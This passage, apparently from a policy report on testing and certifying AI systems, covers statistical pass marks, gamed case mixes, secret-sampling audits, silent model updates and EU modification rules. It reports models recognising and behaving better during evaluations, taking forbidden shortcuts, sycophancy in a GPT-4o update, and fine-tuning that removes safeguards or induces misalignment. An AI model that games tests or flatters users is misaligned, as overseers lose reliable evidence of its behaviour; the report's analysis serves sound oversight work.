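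But developers can also use confidentiality as an excuse, because outsiders can't check whether information deserves protection without seeing it. If a developer alone decides what is too sensitive to show, it can hide results that are merely embarrassing.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their networks. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on its premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The full report could go to the company's board and in some cases a regulator, with a redacted version for everyone else.

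Another proposal is to use AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for the auditors to see directly. This might save a great deal of time, but the auditors would have to trust the AI's output. If the developer supplied both the AI and the documents, the auditors would again be relying on the company's word, so they would at least want to choose the AI themselves and check its output against some documents they were allowed to read.

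Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" to protect outside researchers who do safety research and auditing in good faith, provided they follow established good practice. A developer could do part of this now by promising not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. Legislators would have to decide who counts as acting in good faith and who remains liable if a test causes harm. These questions are manageable, and settling them would increase the number of people testing AI without anyone having to designate, embed or pay them.

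## How much a passed test proves

Even a tester with full access can try a system on only a sample of the cases it will meet, so a pass supports a claim about probability. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) writes that such a claim must specify the system's configuration, an upper limit on its failure rate, the mix of cases that limit applies to, the level of confidence, and the date the claim expires.

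The EU's AI Act requires much less. As deVadoss points out, it doesn't specify how confident an assessor must be. deVadoss also argues that the Act sets no limit on how long a claim holds, but that is only partly right, because certificates from notified bodies last at most four or five years.

### Where the pass mark comes from

Suppose a standard defines what counts as a failure and requires a hiring tool to fail on fewer than 5% of applications. A tester draws 400 applications at random from the agreed mix and counts the failures. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 5% would produce 20 failures on average, but could produce only 14 by chance. The maximum number of failures allowed has to be low enough that an inadequate tool rarely passes by luck.

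If each application has the same independent chance p of ending in failure, the probability of exactly k failures in n trials is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. To find the pass mark, the tester sets p to 5% and adds up the probabilities of no failures, one failure, two failures and so on, stopping before the total exceeds the risk of error that the regulator accepts. deVadoss uses a risk of 2.5%. With 400 trials, the total is 1.9% at 11 failures and 3.6% at 12, so the tool passes with 11 failures or fewer. The tester doesn't need to repeat the sum for worse tools, because they would pass even less often.

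Eleven failures in 400 is a rate of 2.75%, so the tool has to do almost twice as well in the test as the limit requires. The gap allows for luck, because after 11 failures the tester cannot rule out a true rate as high as about 4.9% at this level of confidence. The same formula gives the chance of passing for a tool with any given true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing a 400-trial test |
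|---|---|
| 2% | 89% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 6% | 0.2% |

A tool that fails on 3% of applications is well within the limit but will probably fail the test, so failing is fairly weak evidence that a tool is bad. In a longer test of 1,600 trials, the same tool would pass about 98% of the time, which gives a provider that trusts its product a reason to pay for the extra trials.

The share of certified tools that are bad can be much higher than 2.5%, because it also depends on which tools people submit. Suppose 1,000 tools are tested, and 900 fail on exactly 5% of applications while 100 fail on 2%. About 17 of the bad tools and 89 of the good ones will pass, so roughly one certificate in six will be wrong, even if every tester follows the rule correctly.

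China's standard for chatbots sets a pass mark of 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, which makes no allowance for chance. A service that gives acceptable answers only 89% of the time would pass about one test in six. To keep the risk of wrongly passing a service at 2.5%, the standard would have to fail any service with more than about 81 unacceptable answers, rather than more than 100.

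### Rare failures need very long tests

If a system's failure rate is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

If a regulator will tolerate only one failure in 10,000 cases, the system must complete about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, it can still qualify, but only after about 47,000 trials in total.

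A computer can easily run and mark 30,000 trials when each answer is plainly right or wrong. Marking is much harder when people have to do it. In Reynolds's example of the Ontario employment lawyers, a test of 200 memos can show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 3% only if no more than one memo is defective. If a lawyer needed half an hour to mark each memo, 30,000 memos would take 15,000 hours.

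The trials also have to be independent. A tester who writes 300 questions and rewords each one a hundred times has 30,000 trials, but a system that gets one question wrong will probably get most of its rewordings wrong too. The evidence may be closer in strength to 300 independent trials than to 30,000.

Testers cannot count failures to measure the risk of the catastrophes that the Illinois law covers, because nobody can run a model through thousands of real opportunities to help build a weapon. They look instead for the abilities that would make such a catastrophe possible, and the result is a judgement without a clear error rate.

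### Choosing easy cases

Even a correct calculation can mislead if the test cases differ from the real ones. deVadoss examines several ways this can happen, using simulations and exact calculations with invented failure rates, without testing any real AI system. The results show how large an effect can be under the stated assumptions, but not how often it occurs.

A provider can make the test easier to pass by declaring an easy mix of cases. Suppose the hiring tool fails on 2% of applications for office jobs and 12% of those for warehouse jobs. If the provider declares that nine applications in ten will be for office jobs, the tool fails on 3% of the declared mix and has a 46% chance of passing. If the true split is half and half, the tool fails on 7% of real applications and would almost never pass a test that used the real mix.

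The possible error depends on how far the declared mix is from the real one and how much the failure rates vary. In this example, the provider has put 40% of the cases in the wrong category and the two failure rates are 10 percentage points apart, so the error is 4 points. If the tool did equally well on both kinds of application, a false declaration wouldn't matter. A tester can therefore learn a lot from separate results for each kind, even without knowing the mix.

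deVadoss simulated 500 situations, each with eight kinds of case and failure rates between 1% and 12%. In 421 of them, the system's true failure rate was above the 5% limit. When providers declared the mix honestly, these systems had a 0.2% chance of certification. When providers declared whichever mix suited them best, the chance rose to 45.7%.

The proposed remedy is a financial penalty. After release, the regulator compares the declared mix with the cases the system actually received and charges the provider in proportion to the square of the difference. When deVadoss weighted the penalty at ten times the value of the certificate, the chance of an undeserved certificate fell back to about 0.2%. A small exaggeration may still be profitable, because a provider that halves its exaggeration loses about half the benefit but avoids three quarters of the penalty.

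A firm can also get the mix wrong without lying. In the earlier example, a logistics company started using the software firm's tool for warehouse applicants. A strict penalty would still punish the software firm for its customer's choice, unless the certificate clearly limited the tool to office jobs and somebody enforced the limit.

### A small group inside a good average

A system can pass a test that samples cases in their real-world proportions and still fail too often for a small group. deVadoss gives the example of a group that makes up 1% of cases. The system fails on 15% of that group's cases, three times the 5% limit, and on 2% of everyone else's. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, so it passes a 400-trial test with probability 0.849.

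The test will contain about four cases from the group. The system has a better than even chance of getting all four right. Looking at those four cases separately would prove nothing either way.

Lengthening the whole test makes this worse. With 1,600 trials, the system is almost certain to pass, because its overall average is below the limit and more trials measure that average more precisely.

To certify the group separately, the tester needs a sample from that group. deVadoss calculates that 312 cases would be enough for a system that fails on 2% of the group's cases to have an 80% chance of proving that it treats the group well. If the tester samples cases as they naturally occur, only one in a hundred will come from the group, so the whole test needs 31,200 cases. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, it needs 6,240.

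A tester who can identify the group beforehand can avoid much of this cost by seeking out 312 cases from it. That is feasible for Polish-speaking warehouse applicants. It is harder for a group defined by ethnicity or disability, because employers may not record these and applicants may not want to reveal them to a testing company.

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a regulator wants separate guarantees for 20 groups and accepts a 2.5% risk of error for each. If the system is exactly at the limit for every group, the chance that at least one gets a false pass could be as high as 40%. Keeping the overall risk low requires a stricter rule for each group, and so more test cases. The regulator also has to name the groups before the test, or the provider could pick the ones that happened to do well.

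Lawmakers could reasonably decide that guarantees for every small group cost too much. The certificate should then describe the result as an average, because an applicant from a small group could otherwise read it as a promise about their own treatment.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also pass a test it should fail if it behaves better when it recognises the test. deVadoss models a system that fails on 6% of real cases, which is above the limit, but makes 60% fewer errors on cases it recognises as part of a test. If it recognises none of the cases, it passes 0.2% of the time. If it recognises half, it passes 8.7% of the time. If it recognises all of them, the tester sees a failure rate of 2.4%, and the system passes 74.3% of the time. As with the small group, a longer test would not help, because it would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

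Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real conversations and coding sessions. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models studied also differed between test prompts and real ones.

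Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months, so a regulator can't avoid the problem by buying from a different country.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

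The evidence is mixed on whether models that consider the possibility also act on it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark. That is a larger improvement than the 60% deVadoss assumed. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the comparison comes from a single, rather obvious environment.

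In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what a regulator might fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

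A test can also make a system look worse than it is. This is better for the public than a false pass, but the provider of a good system might pay for months of unnecessary work. Testers can't correct for a model recognizing a test by adding a safety margin, because the error may go either way and may depend on what the model infers the test is about.

Developers do not always publish the information needed to judge this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the company for hardly estimating whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. An assessor would need both estimates to decide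 whether to certify the model.

Testers may decide they can't reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. This was honest, and a mandatory regime should allow it. A law that offers only "pass" and "fail" pressures testers to choose one without good evidence.

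### Making tests harder to recognise

The simplest response is to make tests more realistic. AISI built a test environment that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models suspected a test there much less often than in the standard version of the tool. But realistic tests cost more to build, and models may spot them more easily as they improve.

Testers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Testers need access to the model's internals to do this.

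deVadoss proposes using real cases as the test. Applied to the hiring tool, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. Before the audit period begins, the auditor randomly chooses which 400 of the next 20,000 job applications to examine.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the list yet, and the auditor can't change it later.
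3. The tool ranks all 20,000 applications as usual.
4. Independent markers examine the 400 chosen results and count the failures.
5. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

The tool can't behave better on the chosen cases, because nothing distinguishes them from the others when it handles them. The 400 results therefore give a fair estimate of its true failure rate. In deVadoss's calculation, a system that fails on 6% of real cases passes only 0.2% of the time, however good it is at recognising ordinary tests. The sample is drawn from the real mix of cases, so the provider doesn't have to declare one. The auditor can't alter the list, so it can't drop embarrassing cases to please a client.

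The same sample is also a check on earlier testers. If a testing company certified the tool based on a 2% failure rate and the secret sample shows 6%, the authority that supervises testers has a reason to look into the company's work. The authority wouldn't need to pay for a second set of trials.

### What secret sampling needs

The markers have to be independent of the provider. If the provider decides what counts as a failure, it can spoil the result no matter how carefully the auditor chose the cases, and deVadoss accepts that no statistical method can prevent this. Honest markers can also make mistakes. If they miss 30% of the failures, a system that fails on 6% of cases appears to fail on 4.2%, and its chance of passing rises from 0.2% to 8.7%. Recognising half of the test cases would have the same effect.

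Some failures are hard to see even afterwards. An employer that uses an AI tool to rank applicants never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Whoever marks the tool's work would have to reread the application before seeing the tool's ranking, then judge whether that ranking was reasonable. The marking must also stay hidden from the system until the system has finished its work, since an AI agent with access to the company's files might otherwise find signs of which cases the auditor had chosen.

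The auditor also needs access to users' data. In the hiring example, the employer holds the applications, so an agreement between the auditor and the software firm would not be enough. Applications contain names, addresses and employment histories, and a medical system would involve health records. The auditor would need a lawful reason to read this data, and might have to read it in a secure room at the employer's premises. Removing names helps protect privacy, but it may remove information a marker needs to check for discrimination.

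deVadoss suggests that cloud providers, app stores and other companies that systems depend on could require proof of testing and observe the real mix of cases. They already handle much of the traffic. But they would then become testers in all but name, and some of them sell AI systems of their own. deVadoss leaves open who would supervise them.

Secret sampling works only once people are using the system, so it can't replace a test before release. For some products, a limited trial in which a human checks every decision might fill the gap. In Europe, secret sampling would fit better into the periodic audits that notified bodies carry out after certification. It is also unsuitable for detecting very rare or very serious failures, which a sample of 400 ordinary cases would almost certainly miss.

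Collecting enough cases can also be slow. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a month could supply 400 cases almost at once, but one that receives 50 would need eight months, even if the auditor examined every application. The system's configuration would have to stay the same throughout. If the developer replaced the model after three weeks, the auditor would have results from two different systems, and might not have enough to draw a conclusion about either.

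Finally, a system can change which cases it receives. If the hiring tool regularly ranks Polish speakers too low, some of them may stop applying. Later samples would then contain fewer of the cases it handles badly, and its measured failure rate would fall even though the tool had not improved. deVadoss has no solution for this, and suggests trying the method first on software agents whose work a computer can check, which would at least avoid the difficulties of human marking.

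## How AI systems change after they have been tested

Developers, hosting companies and customers all change AI systems that are already in use, often without changing the name.

### The model, the surrounding system and the world

A model's behaviour depends first on its parameters, which a developer changes when it retrains or fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. A company can also compress a model through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a hosting company may compress or fine-tune a model that somebody else developed.

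The system around the model includes its standing instructions, the filters that block some requests and answers, the documents it searches, its tools, its memory, and the routing that sends each request to a particular model or server. An engineer can rewrite an instruction in minutes without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran on altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

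The world can also change while the system stays the same. In the earlier example, warehouse workers began applying through the hiring tool. Someone may also publish a new way to bypass a filter.

| What changes | Who changes it | Who can see the change | Does the version name change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: retraining, fine-tuning, compression | The developer, a hosting company, or a customer with its own copy | Whoever runs the model, and anyone they tell | Usually for a major release, often not for smaller changes |
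| The surrounding system: instructions, filters, retrieval, tools, routing, memory | The developer, a hosting company, or the firm whose product uses the model | Whoever made the change, though users may notice the effects | Rarely |
| The world: users, data, attacks | Deployers, users, attackers, or nobody in particular | The deployer sees its own users and data, which the provider may not | No |

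*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects the behaviour users see but is not publicly disclosed. An unannounced new filter counts even if the model's parameters stay the same, while replacing the whole model does not count if the developer documents the change and gives the new model a new version name. The paper points out that current rules focus on the model, although many changes happen in the system around it.

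### What a version name guarantees

Developers use *snapshot* names, which often include a date and are meant to identify one fixed version of a model, and *aliases*, which point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. DeepSeek released ten versions under the alias "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. It recorded them in its release notes, so customers who read the notes could have known about the changes, but their software would have moved to each new version automatically. A test result filed under "deepseek-chat" would not identify the version tested.

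Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using only public documents, contract terms and ordinary customer access.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation on how to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list of the versions that aliases currently point to | 2 |
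| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the model being served is the one evaluated | 0 |

Most of these developers evidently test their models and publish a good deal about the results, but they don't link the results to the model a customer uses. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while a customer can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores.

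Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested is the one people use. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them is the version it names.

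Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but these mostly announce new models and prices, and only two developers flag changes that affect safety. One person did the scoring, though the co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure what outsiders can verify, so a low score doesn't show that a developer made secret changes.

Not knowing which version of a model was running can also hinder an investigation. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Without that information, a regulator cannot tell whether a clean test result reflects the fix or a different version.

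### The same model in different places

A tester may also examine the right model through the wrong interface. Testers usually send their questions through an API, which lets other software use a model, because this allows them to automate the tests. Most people instead use a chatbot, which may have different instructions and filters. None of the seven developers in the scorecard that offer both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version its chatbot is running.

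*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared models in ChatGPT with the versions OpenAI offers through its API so that people can evaluate the chatbot's models. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants graded the replies over 20 turns. Harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, was nearly twice as intense from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the behaviour was more intense in ChatGPT. The study covered only 14 opening prompts, but its results suggest that a tester who relied on the API could have overestimated harmful behaviour in ChatGPT for GPT-4o and underestimated it for GPT-5.

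The same model can also differ between hosting companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined that discloses how it has compressed each model. A customer who picks the cheapest host for a well-tested open-weight model may therefore get a version that nobody has tested.

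Replicate, a model host, identifies each deployed model by a hash, which is a code computed from the model's contents. If the contents change, so does the hash. A tester can record the hash and later check that Replicate is serving an identical copy. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so another tester could repeat the original test.

Developers of closed models could offer stronger proof of which model they are running by running it in a sealed part of a computer chip. The hardware would sign each answer with a key tied to the exact model and settings, and an auditor could check the signature without seeing the model. Ristea and Mavroudis think this suits regulatory decisions, but it would need special hardware and a lot of engineering. It would also depend on the developer's cooperation, and a developer that controlled the whole verification system could still cheat.

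### Watching 189 endpoints

Outsiders can look for changes without the developer's help. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues used these logarithms to monitor 189 endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests for a particular model) at ten companies. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply.

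The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes each request alongside other people's. The researchers therefore compared averages from one set of 24 hourly replies with averages from the next 24. Their measure of change was

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens observed, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second sets. They reported a suspected change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the method ignored small shifts.

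It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven companies, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, the model behind a system with a four-year EU certificate would change three or four times before the certificate expired. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where the team watched 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the original files are public.

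The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Most of the suspected changes are therefore unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. At least one, at a company called Chutes, was probably a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens.

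Such monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year for hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two existing methods. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities it needs. A provider could also recognise the single "x" sent as a test and always return the old answer, though customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere.

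A follow-up study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses a method that does not need probabilities. They searched for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model tends to stop one of the two from appearing. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

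Together AI's public notes confirm one of the eight. In January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. It announced the change, but a customer who missed the notice would have been using the new model under the old name.

### Changes behind a fixed name

Even a dated snapshot may not run on a fixed setup. Some OpenAI replies include a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the setup that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from the same account each time, so any variation should have come from OpenAI.

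Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes. Even the steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned its most common code in only 18.8% of replies. A dated version of GPT-4.1 produced 163 codes.

This is consistent with the earlier finding of no detected changes at OpenAI, because the two studies covered different periods and the fingerprint may change with hardware or software changes that barely affect the answers. Nobody compared the models' behaviour from one fingerprint to another. The fingerprint is a poor trigger for retesting, since an assessor who started again every time it changed would never finish. OpenAI has also marked it as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't return it.

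### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

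The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional training signal. Users tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

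OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and the model was still called GPT-4o.

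The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

An outside tester who repeated OpenAI's evaluations would probably have passed the update too. The main problem was outdated test methods rather than late retesting. OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it, but its release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy. The company has since said that it will add one and will block releases over behaviour problems even when other test results look good.

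### Small changes with large effects

A year later, Anthropic had a similar problem without changing a model. Users complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made in March and April 2026. The company had reduced how long the model reasoned by default. A bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, so it seemed forgetful. Finally, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its answers short.

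Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. By 20 April it had fixed or reversed all three changes. Each had affected different users at different times, which made the pattern hard to recognise. The API was unaffected, so an outside tester using it would not have found these problems.

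Routing can cause the same kind of problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that a fault at Anthropic in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester whose requests all went to unaffected servers could have given the model a good report while other customers were getting bad answers.

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways the developer doesn't intend. In a 2024 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. More worryingly for ordinary businesses, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less severely.

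In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model then also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model gave none. When the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class, the effect disappeared.

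Few companies would train a product on code with hidden flaws, so the second experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. But both studies show that a tester can't safely limit a retest to the task the company meant to improve. If the hiring firm fine-tuned its model to read Polish applications better, a test of its Polish alone could miss a new bias against older applicants.

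### An early study of drift

A 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two explicitly different versions of the model. But people often cite it as proof that models change unannounced, and Chishti and colleagues describe the drop as happening "without any version change".

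The measure also exaggerated the decline. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted such code as a failure even if the program inside was correct. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected at the time that a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of ability. Some disagreement between answers is also noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that when the study put the same questions to the same version again, 2.8% of the answers differed in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

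The formatting could still have broken a customer's software. The study is reasonable evidence that an update can disrupt a product, but weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

### Why providers want to change systems quickly

Many updates repair faults. If OpenAI had needed an outside assessment before withdrawing its sycophantic model, hundreds of millions of people might have gone on using it for weeks. Delay would also be harmful when somebody publishes a way round a safeguard, because criminals can use the method until the developer blocks it.

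Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour had improved greatly while the name used to access it stayed the same. In August 2025, another benchmark project had tested the model through an alias that always points to the latest chat version. Harmful behaviours were then roughly ten times as common as helpful ones such as challenging a delusion or suggesting professional help. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 scenarios in October, helpful behaviours were more common than harmful ones. An unfavourable report from August would have been badly out of date within two months, and a rule against changing the tested version would have kept the worse model in use.

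Newer versions are often safer in other comparisons too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that newer models generally behaved less worryingly than older ones from the same family in simulated mental-health conversations. xAI's Grok models were the exception, so a customer can't assume the latest version is the safest.

A model can also become less accurate if nobody updates it, because the world changes after it is trained. Ferrario and Hatherley argue in *Update Opacity* (2026) that stopping updates altogether is therefore not viable.

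A harmful update can look like a repair before its release, as an update to GPT-4o did. A provider can more easily justify acting quickly when it returns to an earlier version, because it already has test results for that version and experience of it in use. A new version may fix the known fault but introduce another. OpenAI still took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, because it wanted to avoid causing new problems.

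Improving an AI system can also mislead the people who oversee it. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Suppose a nurse has learned that a hospital's AI tool exaggerates the risk for elderly patients, and routinely discounts its warnings. If the provider corrects the fault without telling anyone, the nurse may keep discounting warnings that are now accurate.

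## Which changes require a new assessment

Providers update AI systems too often to repeat a full assessment every time, so a testing law has to specify which changes require one. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Regulators of medical devices and cars faced the same problem earlier with software updates and have working rules.

### The EU's definition

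Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For a high-risk system, this gives a sequence of three questions:

1. Did the first assessment foresee or plan the change? If so, the existing assessment still stands.
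2. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on accuracy or human oversight? If so, the system needs a new assessment.
3. If compliance is unaffected, does the change alter the intended purpose? If so, the system again needs a new assessment. Otherwise the provider updates its documentation and carries on.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a retailer. The retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment covered none of this, the changes are probably substantial.

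Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed to make the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE finds no clear answer for any of these changes. Lowering the shortlist score can change who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same.

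Part of the difficulty is that the article covers changes that affect compliance, while *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any new language model would require a new assessment under the recital's wording, but under the article's wording a provider could test the new model first and conclude that nothing relevant had changed. The article is binding, but courts use recitals to interpret it.

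When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Commission's Blue Guide, a general guide to EU product law, lets the maker reuse tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. It also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. This guidance is less useful for AI than for a lift, because fine-tuning can have side effects and the provider may not know which earlier results still hold.

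Article 96 of the Act (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing them. CERRE recommends that they include general criteria, a list of the places where changes occur, and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The EU already has similar guidance, including a flowchart, for software in medical devices.

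Another approach is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in almost the same way. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, it matters whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for manufacturers. But the law covers only cybersecurity, so its examples won't help a provider decide whether an update has made a hiring tool less fair.

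### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a hiring tool might adjust its rankings every week in response to recruiters' decisions. The provider could state that error rates for men and women will never differ by more than two percentage points, and show how it will check this. The tool could then keep learning within that limit without a new assessment.

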